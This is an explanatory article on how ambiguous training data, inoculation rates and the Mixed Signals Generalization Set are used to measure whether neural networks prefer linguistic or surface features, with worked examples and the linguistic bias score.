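# Inoculation rates and ambiguous training data in experiments on which features neural networks prefer

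## What ambiguous training data can show about a learner

A neural network learns to sort sentences into two classes from example sentences labelled 1 or 0. Usually, more than one rule fits the labels. Suppose that every sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", while the sentences labelled 0 have neither. Two rules then account for every label. One is based on whether the sentence contains "the". This is a surface feature, a property that anyone could read off the string without knowing the language, such as its length, its capital letters or whether a given word occurs in it. The other is based on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". This is a linguistic feature, which takes grammatical knowledge to find, since a reader has to know which verb is the main one.

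To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers in computational linguistics deliberately build such training sets, train the network on them, and test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. This matters in practice because ordinary datasets are ambiguous in the same way, and networks trained on them often use the shallower property. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) lists several such failures. Systems that answer questions about pictures made mistakes about green bananas, and systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another misjudged pairs like "man bites dog" and "dog bites man", which contain the same words but differ in meaning.

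### Many rules for one training set

Infinitely many rules fit any finite training set, so something besides the training set must determine which one a learner adopts. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with a blue triangle called a "blick". A learner inclined towards shape will take "blick" to mean a triangle, and one inclined towards colour will take it to mean a blue thing. Both interpretations fit the example, and only a red triangle or a blue square would tell the learners apart.

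McCoy and colleagues use the term inductive bias for the factors that guide a learner to one generalization over another. Gordon and desJardins quote a similar definition from Tom Mitchell's 1980 work: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. Inductive bias is especially important in neural networks because they are so flexible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a family of theorems showing that networks can approximate arbitrary functions, and adds that a network that fits its training inputs well can still behave in any way on other inputs.

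A bias can prevent a learner from learning some rules, or only make it more likely to learn others. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Which Features Matter* that recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, can represent any function but tend to learn functions that depend on words close together. This second kind of bias is usually called a "preference". McCoy and colleagues say a network prefers rule A to rule B if its behaviour is more consistent with A than with B, which doesn't imply that the network has wishes or deliberates.

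### The two-by-two table

Two features, each present or absent, give four kinds of sentence. The examples below come from the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, a benchmark by Warstadt and colleagues. The sentences are odd because a program generated them from templates. The target feature (the one the designer wants the learner to use) is a main verb ending in "-ing", and the competing surface feature is the word "the".

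| | Contains "the" | Does not contain "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb in "-ing" | "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." Target rule: 1. Surface rule: 1. | "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase." Target rule: 1. Surface rule: 0. |
| Main verb not in "-ing" | "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase." Target rule: 0. Surface rule: 1. | "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase." Target rule: 0. Surface rule: 0. |

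In the top left cell, the main verb is "hating" and the sentence contains "the", so both rules give 1. In the bottom right cell, the main verb is "hated" and the sentence has "some vase" and no "the", so both rules give 0. Ambiguous data consists of sentences from these two cells. A network could follow either rule through the whole training set without error, and since training works by reducing error, the labels don't favour either rule.

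The remaining cells hold disambiguating examples. The top-right sentence is a target-only example. It has the target feature but not the surface feature, so the target rule gives 1 and the surface rule gives 0. The bottom-left sentence is a surface-only example, so the predictions are reversed. All four sentences contain a verb in "-ing", which in the bottom row is "destroying", inside an embedded clause, so searching for those three letters would not help a network.

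It helps to test both disambiguating cells and score them separately, as Jha and colleagues do under the names "weak-only" (surface-only) and "strong-only" (target-only). When the correct labels follow the target rule, a network that has learned the surface rule gets the ambiguous sentences right and nearly all the disambiguating ones wrong. Accuracy that far below chance on the disambiguating sentences is characteristic of the surface rule. A network that answers 1 to everything gets every target-only sentence right while using neither feature, and only its errors on surface-only sentences reveal this. Jha and colleagues point out that low accuracy on target-only sentences can mean either that the network fails to detect the target feature or that it detects the feature without connecting it to the label.

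### The poverty-of-the-stimulus design

Training on the ambiguous cells and testing on the disambiguating ones is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus design. The name comes from an argument about children, which Warstadt and Bowman (2020) set out in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* Children hear questions like "Has the cat gone?", which fit both a rule about structure (move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front) and a rule about word order (move the first auxiliary, or the last). Learners of English always arrive at the structural rule. Noam Chomsky argued that if the speech around them favours neither rule, their preference for structure must be innate.

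Critics mostly disputed the premise that the learner's data are ambiguous. Pullum and Scholz searched text collections and found sentences that only the structural rule explains. Legate and Yang replied that such sentences are too rare to affect learning much, while Reali and Christiansen thought that the rest of the language supplies indirect evidence. So the original dispute was already partly about how many disambiguating sentences it takes to change what a learner concludes.

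In *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, Wilson (2006) avoided the dispute by controlling the input himself, a procedure he called the poverty of the stimulus method. Twenty-two American students learned a spoken game in which "k" at the start of a made-up word became "ch", and hard "g" became "j". One group heard the change only before the vowel of "keep", the other only before the vowel of "cape". After 32 exposure trials, eight of which illustrated the change, and two minutes of arithmetic, the students responded to 80 test words, including words with the vowel that Wilson had withheld.

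The students who had learned the game on the "keep" vowel changed "k" in 44% of test words with that vowel but only 13% of words with the "cape" vowel, and changed "g" in 52% and 14%. The students who had learned it on the "cape" vowel changed "k" about equally often with the familiar vowel (19%) and the new one (20%), and did the same with "g" (49% and 48%). They extended the change fully to a vowel on which they had no evidence, while the other group hardly did. Languages show the same asymmetry. Those that make the change before the "cape" vowel generally also make it before the "keep" vowel, but the reverse does not hold. The sample was small, with eleven people per group, and the standard errors run to about 12 percentage points. Wilson says the input to such an experiment is indisputably impoverished, though he allows that adult participants bring knowledge from elsewhere.

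Experiments of the same form on neural networks go back at least to 2001, before the method had Wilson's name. McCoy and colleagues used it to compare network architectures, and Warstadt and Bowman applied it to BERT, a widely used network for processing sentences. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues train networks on text in which a verb could be agreeing with either its subject or the nearest noun, then test them on sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. They state that they borrow the design and claim nothing about the debate over children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which aims to address that debate, calls for tests at the scale of a child's experience, under 100 million words by the age of five, with direct control over how much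 disambiguating evidence the text contains.

The sentences in a test of this kind separate two rules, but a third rule may give the same answers as one of them on every sentence. Warstadt and Bowman worried, for instance, that a network might recognise their acceptable questions by the word "who" next to an auxiliary ("who is"), without grasping the sentence's structure. They added questions containing "who went" to block that shortcut. They concede that it is impossible to block every such shortcut, and so impossible to establish that a network has adopted any particular rule.

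Their fallback is to use several unrelated tasks. BERT's answers fitted the structural rule in three of four, and they ask how likely this would be if BERT were really using some arbitrary surface rule in each. There are four ways to classify a pair of test sentences, so they assume a chance of 1/4 per task of matching the structural rule by accident. The chance of matching in at least three tasks out of four is then

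4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256, or about 5%.

The figure depends on the assumptions that a surface rule is equally likely to produce each of the four classifications and that the tasks are independent. The rules that a network learns easily may well be spread less evenly. Still, agreement across tasks is better evidence than a high score on one, and agreement across repeated runs is better evidence than a high score in one run. McCoy and colleagues trained one architecture many times, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The share of test questions that began with the word the structural rule predicts ranged from 17% to 90%, so a researcher who saw only a run at either end could have been confident and wrong about that architecture.

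### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Wilson's participants already spoke English, and most of the networks in the later experiments have had a comparable head start from pretraining. A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and in a new network they are random. In pretraining, researchers adjust the weights by having the network predict words in a large body of raw text. The network predicts the next word in a string or, in BERT's case, a word that the training program has hidden. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

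After pretraining, researchers fine-tune the network by adding a small classifying layer and training on labelled data, usually adjusting the old weights along with the new layer. In an ambiguous experiment, the labelled data are the ambiguous sentences. For example, Warstadt and Bowman generated 10,000 training sentences for each of their tasks and fine-tuned BERT 20 times per task, changing only the starting weights of the added layer.

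The learner under test is therefore the pretrained network, and its inductive bias at the start of fine-tuning includes whatever it learned in pretraining. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of biases from networks trained from scratch. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* calls for research on the bias that architectures and algorithms have before they take in any data. An ambiguous test on one pretrained network measures this initial bias together with the bias from pretraining. To separate the two, researchers have to compare networks of the same design pretrained on different amounts of text.

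### Representing a feature and preferring it

Pretraining could change the outcome of an ambiguous test by giving the network a feature it lacked or by changing which of two available features it uses. Warstadt and colleagues stress this difference. A network represents a feature if a classifier can learn to detect that feature from the network's internal states. A network may represent the form of the main verb well and still, after fine-tuning on ambiguous data, sort sentences by whether they contain "the".

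We can therefore infer a preference only when the network can learn both features. Someone who cannot see colour and takes "blick" to mean a triangle has not shown a preference for shape. Similarly, a network that cannot locate main verbs will rely on "the" after ambiguous training, and its test scores will look just like those of a network that can locate main verbs but relies on "the" anyway.

Researchers check that a network can learn each feature by using unambiguous control tasks, in which one feature alone determines the label. Warstadt and colleagues considered a feature based on whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", but dropped it because only the network with the most pretraining could learn it even in isolation. Surface features need the same check. Their networks are versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that splits words into fragments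 before processing them, so some facts that are obvious to a person reading the string are not trivial for the network. McCoy and colleagues apply a similar standard when they set aside one simple recurrent network because it could not reliably reproduce or transform sentences of the kind it had trained on, often confusing words of the same part of speech. They treat its behaviour on the disambiguating sentences as uninformative. Even when a network passes the controls for both features, one feature may be much easier to learn than the other.

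Fully ambiguous training data are an idealisation. Warstadt and colleagues note that natural training data often contain some evidence for the linguistic rule over the simple surface one. The usefulness of a preference measured on fully ambiguous data therefore depends on how quickly the preference changes once such evidence appears. Three things could affect the result. One is leakage, in which a few disambiguating examples slip by accident into data meant to be ambiguous. Another is the inoculation rate, the share of the training set that researchers deliberately give to disambiguating examples labelled by the target rule. The third is the amount of pretraining, which in their experiments ranges from one million to about 30 billion words. These factors are hard to separate. Ten disambiguating sentences in a training set of 10,000 are leakage if they are accidental and an inoculation rate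 of 0.1% if they are deliberate, and ten may be more than enough to change one network's preference but far too few for another pretrained on less text.

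## Inoculation: adding a few examples, and what the number needed measures

The term "inoculation" comes from a method for finding out why a trained network fails a test. By 2019, researchers had published several challenge datasets, which alter ordinary test items so that networks do much worse on them but people do not. A network may fail because its training data lacked similar examples, or because it cannot learn what the test requires. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed to tell these apart by fine-tuning the network on a few examples from the challenge dataset and seeing whether it adapts. In their metaphor, the network is the patient and the challenge data are the pathogen.

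They start with a network already trained on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on both the original test and the challenge test. The difference is the performance gap. They then continue training on a small set of challenge examples, up to 1,000, and stop when accuracy on held-out data from the original task has not improved for five epochs (full passes through the added examples). Using the original task for this decision avoids using up more challenge examples and checks that the network still performs well on it. They then measure both accuracies again. They repeat the procedure with sets of different sizes, where each larger set contains the smaller ones.

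### Three outcomes

If the gap closes and accuracy on the original test does not fall, Liu and colleagues conclude that the network was capable all along and that its original training data lacked variety. If neither accuracy changes, they conclude that the weakness lies in the network. If accuracy on the original test falls, the added examples conflict with the original data, perhaps because the labels occur in different proportions or because one dataset contains accidental cues that the other lacks.

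All three outcomes appeared when they applied the method to MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a network classifies whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Networks trained on MultiNLI tend to answer "contradiction" when they encounter a word like "not". Naik and colleagues built a challenge dataset in 2018 to exploit this. They added "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. A hypothesis that follows from its premise but ends in this phrase is a surface-only example, because it has the surface feature (a negation word) without the target feature (a contradiction). Their word overlap dataset adds "and true is true" instead.

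Liu and colleagues tested two existing networks, the decomposable attention model (2016) and ESIM (2017). Both quickly closed the gap on negation and word overlap. ESIM needed only 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, to close over 90% of the gap on each, and its accuracy on the original test stayed high. But every altered hypothesis ends in the same phrase, so a network could succeed by learning to ignore that phrase. The 100 examples may have taught ESIM little about "not" in other sentences.

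Misspelled words gave the opposite result, with neither network closing much of the gap or losing accuracy on the original test. A version of ESIM that also reads words letter by letter did no better, so the difficulty was not only in how the network represents single words.

On a dataset of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the decomposable attention model with 750, but both became substantially worse at the original task. It would be surprising if a network had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not have to. The dataset has 7,596 pairs, a third with each label, and three rules classify most of them without looking at a number:

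1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment" (the hypothesis follows). This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

Together, the rules correctly label 6,233 pairs, or 82%, compared with a third for guessing. These surface rules don't generally hold in MultiNLI, which would explain the damage to the original task. So a few examples can move a network from one surface rule to another.

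Something similar happened in reading comprehension. Jia and Liang's test adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training on 400 of these examples closed more than 60% of the gap for one network but lowered its score on the original test by 7%. Since the misleading sentence always comes last, the network probably learned to skip the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes the same trade-off in a large pretrained RoBERTa network that judges statements about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on the harder items but reduced it on the original tests.

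Two details of the method affect how far we can trust the counts. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each number of examples, and reported the result from the one that scored best on the challenge test. Their 100 examples are therefore a best case, and a researcher who fixed the learning rate in advance might need more. The method also requires a fairly even mix of labels. In one of Naik and colleagues' datasets every pair is a contradiction, so a network could close the gap by always giving that answer.

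### Adding examples afterwards or mixing them in

In this procedure the network has already learned a rule before it trains on any challenge examples, and from then on it trains only on those. The added examples are a tiny share of all its training data but 100% of the last stage, in which the network can forget what it learned before. Most experiments on feature preferences instead mix the disambiguating examples into the training set from the start, as Warstadt and colleagues do at rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. The term "inoculation rate" has a clear meaning only when the examples are mixed in this way.

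In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Min, McCoy and colleagues mixed examples into MultiNLI in this way. BERT trained on MultiNLI tends to make the "man bites dog" mistake, answering "entailment" when the hypothesis merely reuses the words of the premise. Min and colleagues asked whether BERT fails to represent the syntax, or represents it but lacks examples showing that the task requires it. If BERT only lacks examples, adding a few should be enough to correct the mistake.

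"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI and added 101, 405 or 1,215 of the resulting pairs to BERT's training set. On test items where word overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT's average accuracy rose from 0.28 without the added pairs to 0.73 with the largest set. Its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 0.84, but it became less accurate on items where word overlap gives the right answer. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on the syntactic information in the pairs.

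By contrast, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained BERT on added examples after it had finished training on MultiNLI. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2% after 4,000 examples of one kind and by up to 6.5% after a larger number of another. These studies differ in their examples as well as their timing, so the comparison doesn't prove that mixing protected the original task, though that is a plausible explanation.

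Inoculation prompting is a different technique with a similar name. It changes the training prompts, not the share of disambiguating examples. It adds to those prompts an instruction to produce an unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction at test time. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the technique independently (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues).

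### How many examples an ideal learner would need

The number of examples needed may not measure how strongly a network prefers the surface rule. An idealised calculation illustrates what the number would measure in the simplest case, but it does not describe any real network.

Suppose a learner considers only two rules, the surface rule and the target rule, and initially assigns a much higher probability to the surface rule. Let B be the natural logarithm of the initial odds in favor of the surface rule. The learner also assumes that a fraction e of labels are wrong at random, with e below one half. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by the probability of its label under the surface rule divided by its probability under the target rule.

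On an ambiguous example the rules predict the same label, so they assign it the same probability. The ratio is 1, and the odds don't change however many ambiguous examples there are. On a disambiguating example labelled by the target rule, the target rule gives the label a probability of 1 − e. Under the surface rule the label could only be an error, which has probability e. The example therefore favours the target rule by a factor of (1 − e)/e, and after n such examples the log-odds for the surface rule are

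B − n × ln((1 − e)/e).

The learner changes its mind when this falls below zero, so the number needed is

n = B / ln((1 − e)/e), rounded up.

Suppose the initial odds are a billion to one, so B is about 20.7. If the learner assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, each disambiguating example contributes ln 99, or about 4.6, and the learner needs five examples. At 10%, each example contributes ln 9, or about 2.2, and the learner needs ten. At 40%, it needs 52.

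The number needed therefore depends on both the learner's initial preference and how much weight the learner gives the labels, and we can't calculate either of these from the number without knowing the other. The number also grows slowly with the odds. Odds of a billion billion to one require only about twice as many examples as odds of a billion to one.

For this learner, the effect of disambiguating examples depends on their number, not their rate. Five such examples have the same effect in a training set of 1,000 (0.5%) as in a training set of a million (0.0005%).

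This changes if the learner has to estimate the error rate from the data. Suppose it starts by treating all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally probable under either rule. k disambiguating examples among N ambiguous ones then favour the target rule by a factor equal to the number of ways of choosing k items from N + k. Overcoming odds of a billion to one takes six disambiguating examples alongside 100 ambiguous ones, but only three alongside 10,000. After a long run of examples that fit both rules, labelling errors look rare, so each exception to the surface rule is stronger evidence against it. More ambiguous data would therefore make inoculation easier, even though the inoculation rate is lower.

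Real networks can need far more examples than this. If a network needed 100 and we assumed a 1% error rate, the formula would imply initial odds of about 10²⁰⁰ to one. More likely, the network isn't choosing between two rules in this way.

### Keeping the surface rule and memorising the exceptions

A network can also keep using the surface rule and memorise the exceptions, recognising each by incidental details such as its particular combination of words. The two-rule calculation leaves out this third hypothesis, which fits every training label just as the target rule does.

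*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a small artificial task. Each input contains a target feature that always matches the label and a surface feature that matches it in 90% of training examples. The researchers scaled up the surface feature so that a network would learn it sooner. With only these two features in the input, the network first used the surface feature, then switched to the target feature because of the 10% of examples that were exceptions. When the researchers added random noise unique to each input, the network used the noise to memorise the exceptions. With no training error left to reduce, it didn't learn the target feature, and it got new exceptions wrong.

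They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If there is enough noise to memorise from and the surface feature is strong enough, the classifier follows the surface feature on new inputs whenever that feature matches more than 50.1% of the training labels. Under those conditions, no inoculation rate below about half would change the rule. The conditions are extreme: the training set must be very large (the result holds in the limit), and training must pick up the surface feature much faster than anything else. But the result shows that there can be cases where no small number of examples works.

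Larger networks have more room to memorise. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. They gave extra weight to rare combinations, such as blond men, and recorded the worst-group error, which is the error rate on whichever combination the network classified least accurately. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on its training photographs and 25.6% on new ones. The large networks classified every training photograph correctly but had a worst-group error above 60% on new ones.

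Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks favour whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. A network using the surface rule has to memorise the exceptions to it, while one using the target rule has to memorise the examples on which the target feature is too noisy to give the right answer. The number of these noisy examples grows with the whole training set, so which rule the network favours depends on how many exceptions there are relative to everything else, and the rate becomes important again.

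They tested this by keeping the smallest group whole and cutting the other groups to the same size, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. The smallest group had as many examples as before but made up a much larger share of the training set. An ideal learner with a fixed error rate would not respond to the change in share.

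It is less clear that the argument applies to sentences generated from templates. In those sentences the target feature predicts every label correctly, so a network using the target rule would have nothing to memorise. By Sagawa and colleagues' reasoning, a few exceptions should then be enough to make the network prefer the target rule, unless it has trouble detecting the target feature.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks memorise exceptions. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied a network that separates waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird. For landbirds on water, accuracy was 47.8% on training pictures and 35.7% on new ones. For landbirds on land, it was about 97% on both. Switching off up to three units changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage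 points on the mismatched pictures, but by at most 2.2 on the matched ones. Test accuracy on the mismatched pictures stayed fairly stable when such units were altered, which would be expected if the units stored particular training pictures. Still, the network misclassified more than half of its training landbirds on water, so memorisation explains only part of how it handled exceptions.

### How often an example recurs

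Networks also differ from the ideal learner in how they respond to repetition. The ideal learner gets no new evidence from seeing the same example twice. In gradient training, an example changes the weights each time it appears, by an amount that depends on how wrong the network currently is about it, so ten sentences shown 20 times each produce 200 changes. These changes may also be far apart. With batches of 32 sentences and an inoculation rate of 0.1%, a disambiguating sentence appears about once in 31 batches. Between appearances, the ambiguous sentences can keep strengthening the surface rule until the network fits them closely.

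Few experiments vary repetition separately from the number of different examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, does so for inoculation prompting, where the training responses combine a wanted trait (such as writing in French) with an unwanted one (such as writing in capitals). They added responses with only the wanted trait and varied both the number of different responses and their share of the training. Repeating the same responses made the unwanted trait appear less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, but did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait. Adding more different responses did strengthen it. The task is quite different from sorting sentences into two classes, but the results suggest that the number of different examples and their share of the training can have separate effects.

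Sagawa and colleagues found that giving rare examples more weight, which resembles repeating them, did not help by itself in their large networks. They explain that when a linear classifier can fit every training example, training ends at the same solution with or without the weights.

### Testing for a change of rule

Testing a network on exceptions it has not trained on shows whether it has adopted the target rule or memorised the exceptions in its training set, as Bayat and colleagues point out. Accuracy on the training set can't show this, because both kinds of network get everything right there.

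Testing on new examples from the same source may not be enough to show what a model has learned, though. Rozen and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues' method on these grounds, because its challenge test closely resembles the added examples. They trained BERT on pairs such as "lasted more than 7 years" and "lasted more than 2 years", and after about 10,000 examples it seemed to have learned to compare numbers. Then they trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect that it had mostly memorised which number was larger in each pair.

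A useful test therefore includes disambiguating examples that differ from the added ones in wording or construction. The table gives the expected results on disambiguating examples.

| What the network has learned | Examples it trained on | New examples of the same form | New examples of a different form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rule only | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Surface rule plus memorised exceptions | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
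| Surface rule plus a narrow correction, such as disregarding one phrase | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Target rule | Right | Right | Right |

Min and colleagues ran a test of this kind. All their added pairs involved swapping subject and object, but with the largest set, of 1,215 pairs, BERT's score on sentences with prepositional phrases also rose, from 0.41 to 0.89. For example, it correctly classified "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" as not implying that the doctors saw the manager. Memorising the added sentences would not explain that improvement, and nor would a correction limited to swapped subjects and objects. On test items that swap subject and object, BERT scored 0.53 with 101 added pairs and 1.00 with 405. On passive sentences it reached only 0.13 with all 1,215, so the new rule did not extend to every construction.

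## The Mixed Signals Generalization Set: how it is built and scored

Min and colleagues tested BERT on constructions they had not added to its training, which let them tell a narrow correction from a broader one. Warstadt and colleagues build a similar check into every task of the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS, pronounced "messages"). A program writes the sentences by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, and it uses different templates for training and testing.

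The benchmark pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Nine control tasks cover the features one at a time.

### The nine features

Every feature is a yes-or-no property of a sentence. The surface features are:

- **Absolute position:** the sentence begins with "the".
- **Length:** the sentence has more than a set number of words. The number differs between tasks, because some linguistic features need longer sentences than others.
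- **Lexical content:** the sentence contains "the".
- **Relative position:** "the" comes before "a", where in the other class "a" comes before "the".
- **Orthography:** the sentence is in title case, like "The Cat Chased a Mouse".

The linguistic features are:

- **Morphology:** the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, as in "The cats slept", where the other class has a plural present-tense verb, as in "The cats meow".
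- **Syntactic category:** the sentence contains an adjective, so "Lincoln was tall" has the feature and "Lincoln was president" does not.
- **Syntactic construction:** the sentence contains what linguists call the control construction. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same but lacks the feature, because "likely" describes the whole event and not Sue.
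- **Syntactic position:** the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr".

### One paradigm of eight sentences

For the ambiguous tasks, the program generates sentences in sets of eight, which Warstadt and colleagues call paradigms. Within a set, it varies the linguistic feature, the surface feature and the domain, which is the group of templates a sentence comes from. Training sentences are in-domain and test sentences are out-of-domain. The paradigm below pairs syntactic position with lexical content. Its first four sentences appear in the two-by-two table near the start.

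| Domain and use | Sentence | Linguistic label | Surface label |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, training | "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." | 1 | 1 |
| In-domain, training | "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase." | 0 | 0 |
| In-domain, inoculation | "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase." | 1 | 0 |
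| In-domain, inoculation | "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase." | 0 | 1 |
| Out-of-domain, test | "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children." | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-domain, test | "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children." | 0 | 1 |
| Out-of-domain, auxiliary | "These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children." | 1 | 1 |
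| Out-of-domain, auxiliary | "These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children." | 0 | 0 |

The training pair is ambiguous, and pairs like it make up 99% to 100% of the training set. The inoculation pair is the same except that "the" and "some" are swapped, so the two rules give different labels. During training, the network gets only the linguistic label for the inoculation pair.

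Inoculating sentences replace ambiguous ones, so the training set stays at 10,000 sentences. Rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% therefore correspond to 10, 30 and 100 inoculating sentences. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tune for five epochs, so at the lowest rate the network trains on each of the ten sentences five times.

The test pair is also disambiguating, but its sentences have a different structure. In the in-domain sentences, the main verb comes before the clause about the vase. In the out-of-domain sentences, the extra clause is inside the subject ("These reports that all students built that school"), and the main verb comes after it. A network that has learned to ignore "the" only in sentences like the in-domain ones will not do well on this pair.

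The two rules agree on the auxiliary pair, so a network that follows either one should get both sentences right. Errors on this pair suggest that what the network learned in training does not carry over to the new templates. If so, its answers on the test pair are little evidence of which rule it prefers.

Auxiliary sentences can also reveal a rule that the designers did not intend. In the in-domain sentences above, the main verb is always the first verb, so the training labels also fit the rule "answer 1 if the first verb ends in '-ing'". The first verbs in the test pair are "built" and "building", so the first-verb rule and the surface rule both give 0 and 1, and the pair cannot separate them. On the auxiliary pair, the surface rule gives 1 and 0, while the first-verb rule still gives 0 and 1. Warstadt and colleagues vary the position of the clauses across templates, which should make this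 rule harder to learn, but the labels in another task could fit a similar unintended rule.

### Keeping the network from memorising

To explain why they use separate domains, Warstadt and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers reached perfect scores on arbitrary tasks with random labels when the training and test sentences came from the same source.

When a task depends on knowing particular words, they split the vocabulary as well as the templates between training and test. The irregular verbs in the morphology test sentences don't appear as irregular verbs in training, so a network can't pass by memorising a list. It must already have learned in pretraining that the new verbs are of the same kind. They split the adjectives the same way, along with words like "eager" and "likely" that determine the syntactic construction. Every word stem in the vocabulary occurs in the pretraining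 text, so a failure should not come from an unknown word.

Syntactic position is an exception. Its "-ing" verbs are the same in both domains, and only the change of templates protects the task.

Smaller precautions deal with cues within the templates. An adjective after "was" is always a single lowercase word, so the out-of-domain sentences include single-word nouns like "president" in the same position. For morphology, the contrasting examples use plural present-tense verbs because many other forms carry an obvious marker, such as a final "-s" or the auxiliary "have", and a model could succeed just by spotting it. For relative position, the sentences generally have four places for an article or similar word. There are six ways to put "the" in one of them and "a" in a later one, and the templates divide these between training and test.

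The sentences are often implausible ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"). Warstadt and colleagues argue that this should not affect a network that really encodes the features, since plausibility is independent of all of them.

### The control tasks and the 0.7 threshold

The program generates the control sentences in sets of four, varying the single feature and the domain. The test again uses new templates. The score is a Matthews correlation (defined below), where 1 means every answer is right and 0 is the average score from guessing.

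Warstadt and colleagues apply the controls separately to each combination of pretrained network and learning rate. If a combination scores below 0.7 on the control for a feature, they remove its results on every task that involves that feature. A score of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy on a balanced test with equal error rates in the two classes. Each combination has 80 results on ambiguous tasks (20 tasks at four inoculation rates, counting zero). Failing the control for a linguistic feature removes 20 of them, and failing the control for a surface feature removes 16.

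Most of their networks score close to 1 on most controls. The exceptions are syntactic category and syntactic construction, on which networks pretrained on fewer than 100 million words do poorly. Dropping those results is right, but the overall figures for networks with little pretraining then cover fewer tasks, and give more weight to morphology and syntactic position, than the figures for networks with more pretraining. The single-task plots avoid this problem by showing the excluded runs as grey points.

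Passing a control is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Scores of 0.75 and 1.00 both pass, but a feature that a network finds only 87% of the time is at a disadvantage against one it finds every time. The way a feature appears in the sentences sometimes depends on the feature it is paired with, so control sentences can differ from those in the ambiguous task. For example, the word limit for length changes with the linguistic feature.

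### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score (LBS) is the Matthews correlation between a network's answers and the linguistic labels on the disambiguating test sentences. Brian Matthews published the measure in 1975 for comparing predicted with observed protein structures. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (Samuel, 2023) describes the LBS as the same measure under a new name.

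To compute it, sort the test answers into four counts:

- TP: target-only sentences that the network labels 1 (right)
- FN: target-only sentences that it labels 0 (wrong)
- TN: surface-only sentences that it labels 0 (right)
- FP: surface-only sentences that it labels 1 (wrong)

Then

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)).

Suppose a test has 50 sentences of each kind, and the network gets 35 of each right and 15 wrong. The numerator is 35 × 35 − 15 × 15 = 1,000. Each of the four sums under the root is 50, so the denominator is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the score is 0.4. When the two kinds of sentence are equally common and the network is equally accurate on both, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, which here is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

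A network scores +1 if it follows the linguistic rule on every test sentence, and −1 if it follows the surface rule on every one and so gets them all wrong. One score can cover both rules because every test sentence is disambiguating, meaning that the two rules give it opposite labels.

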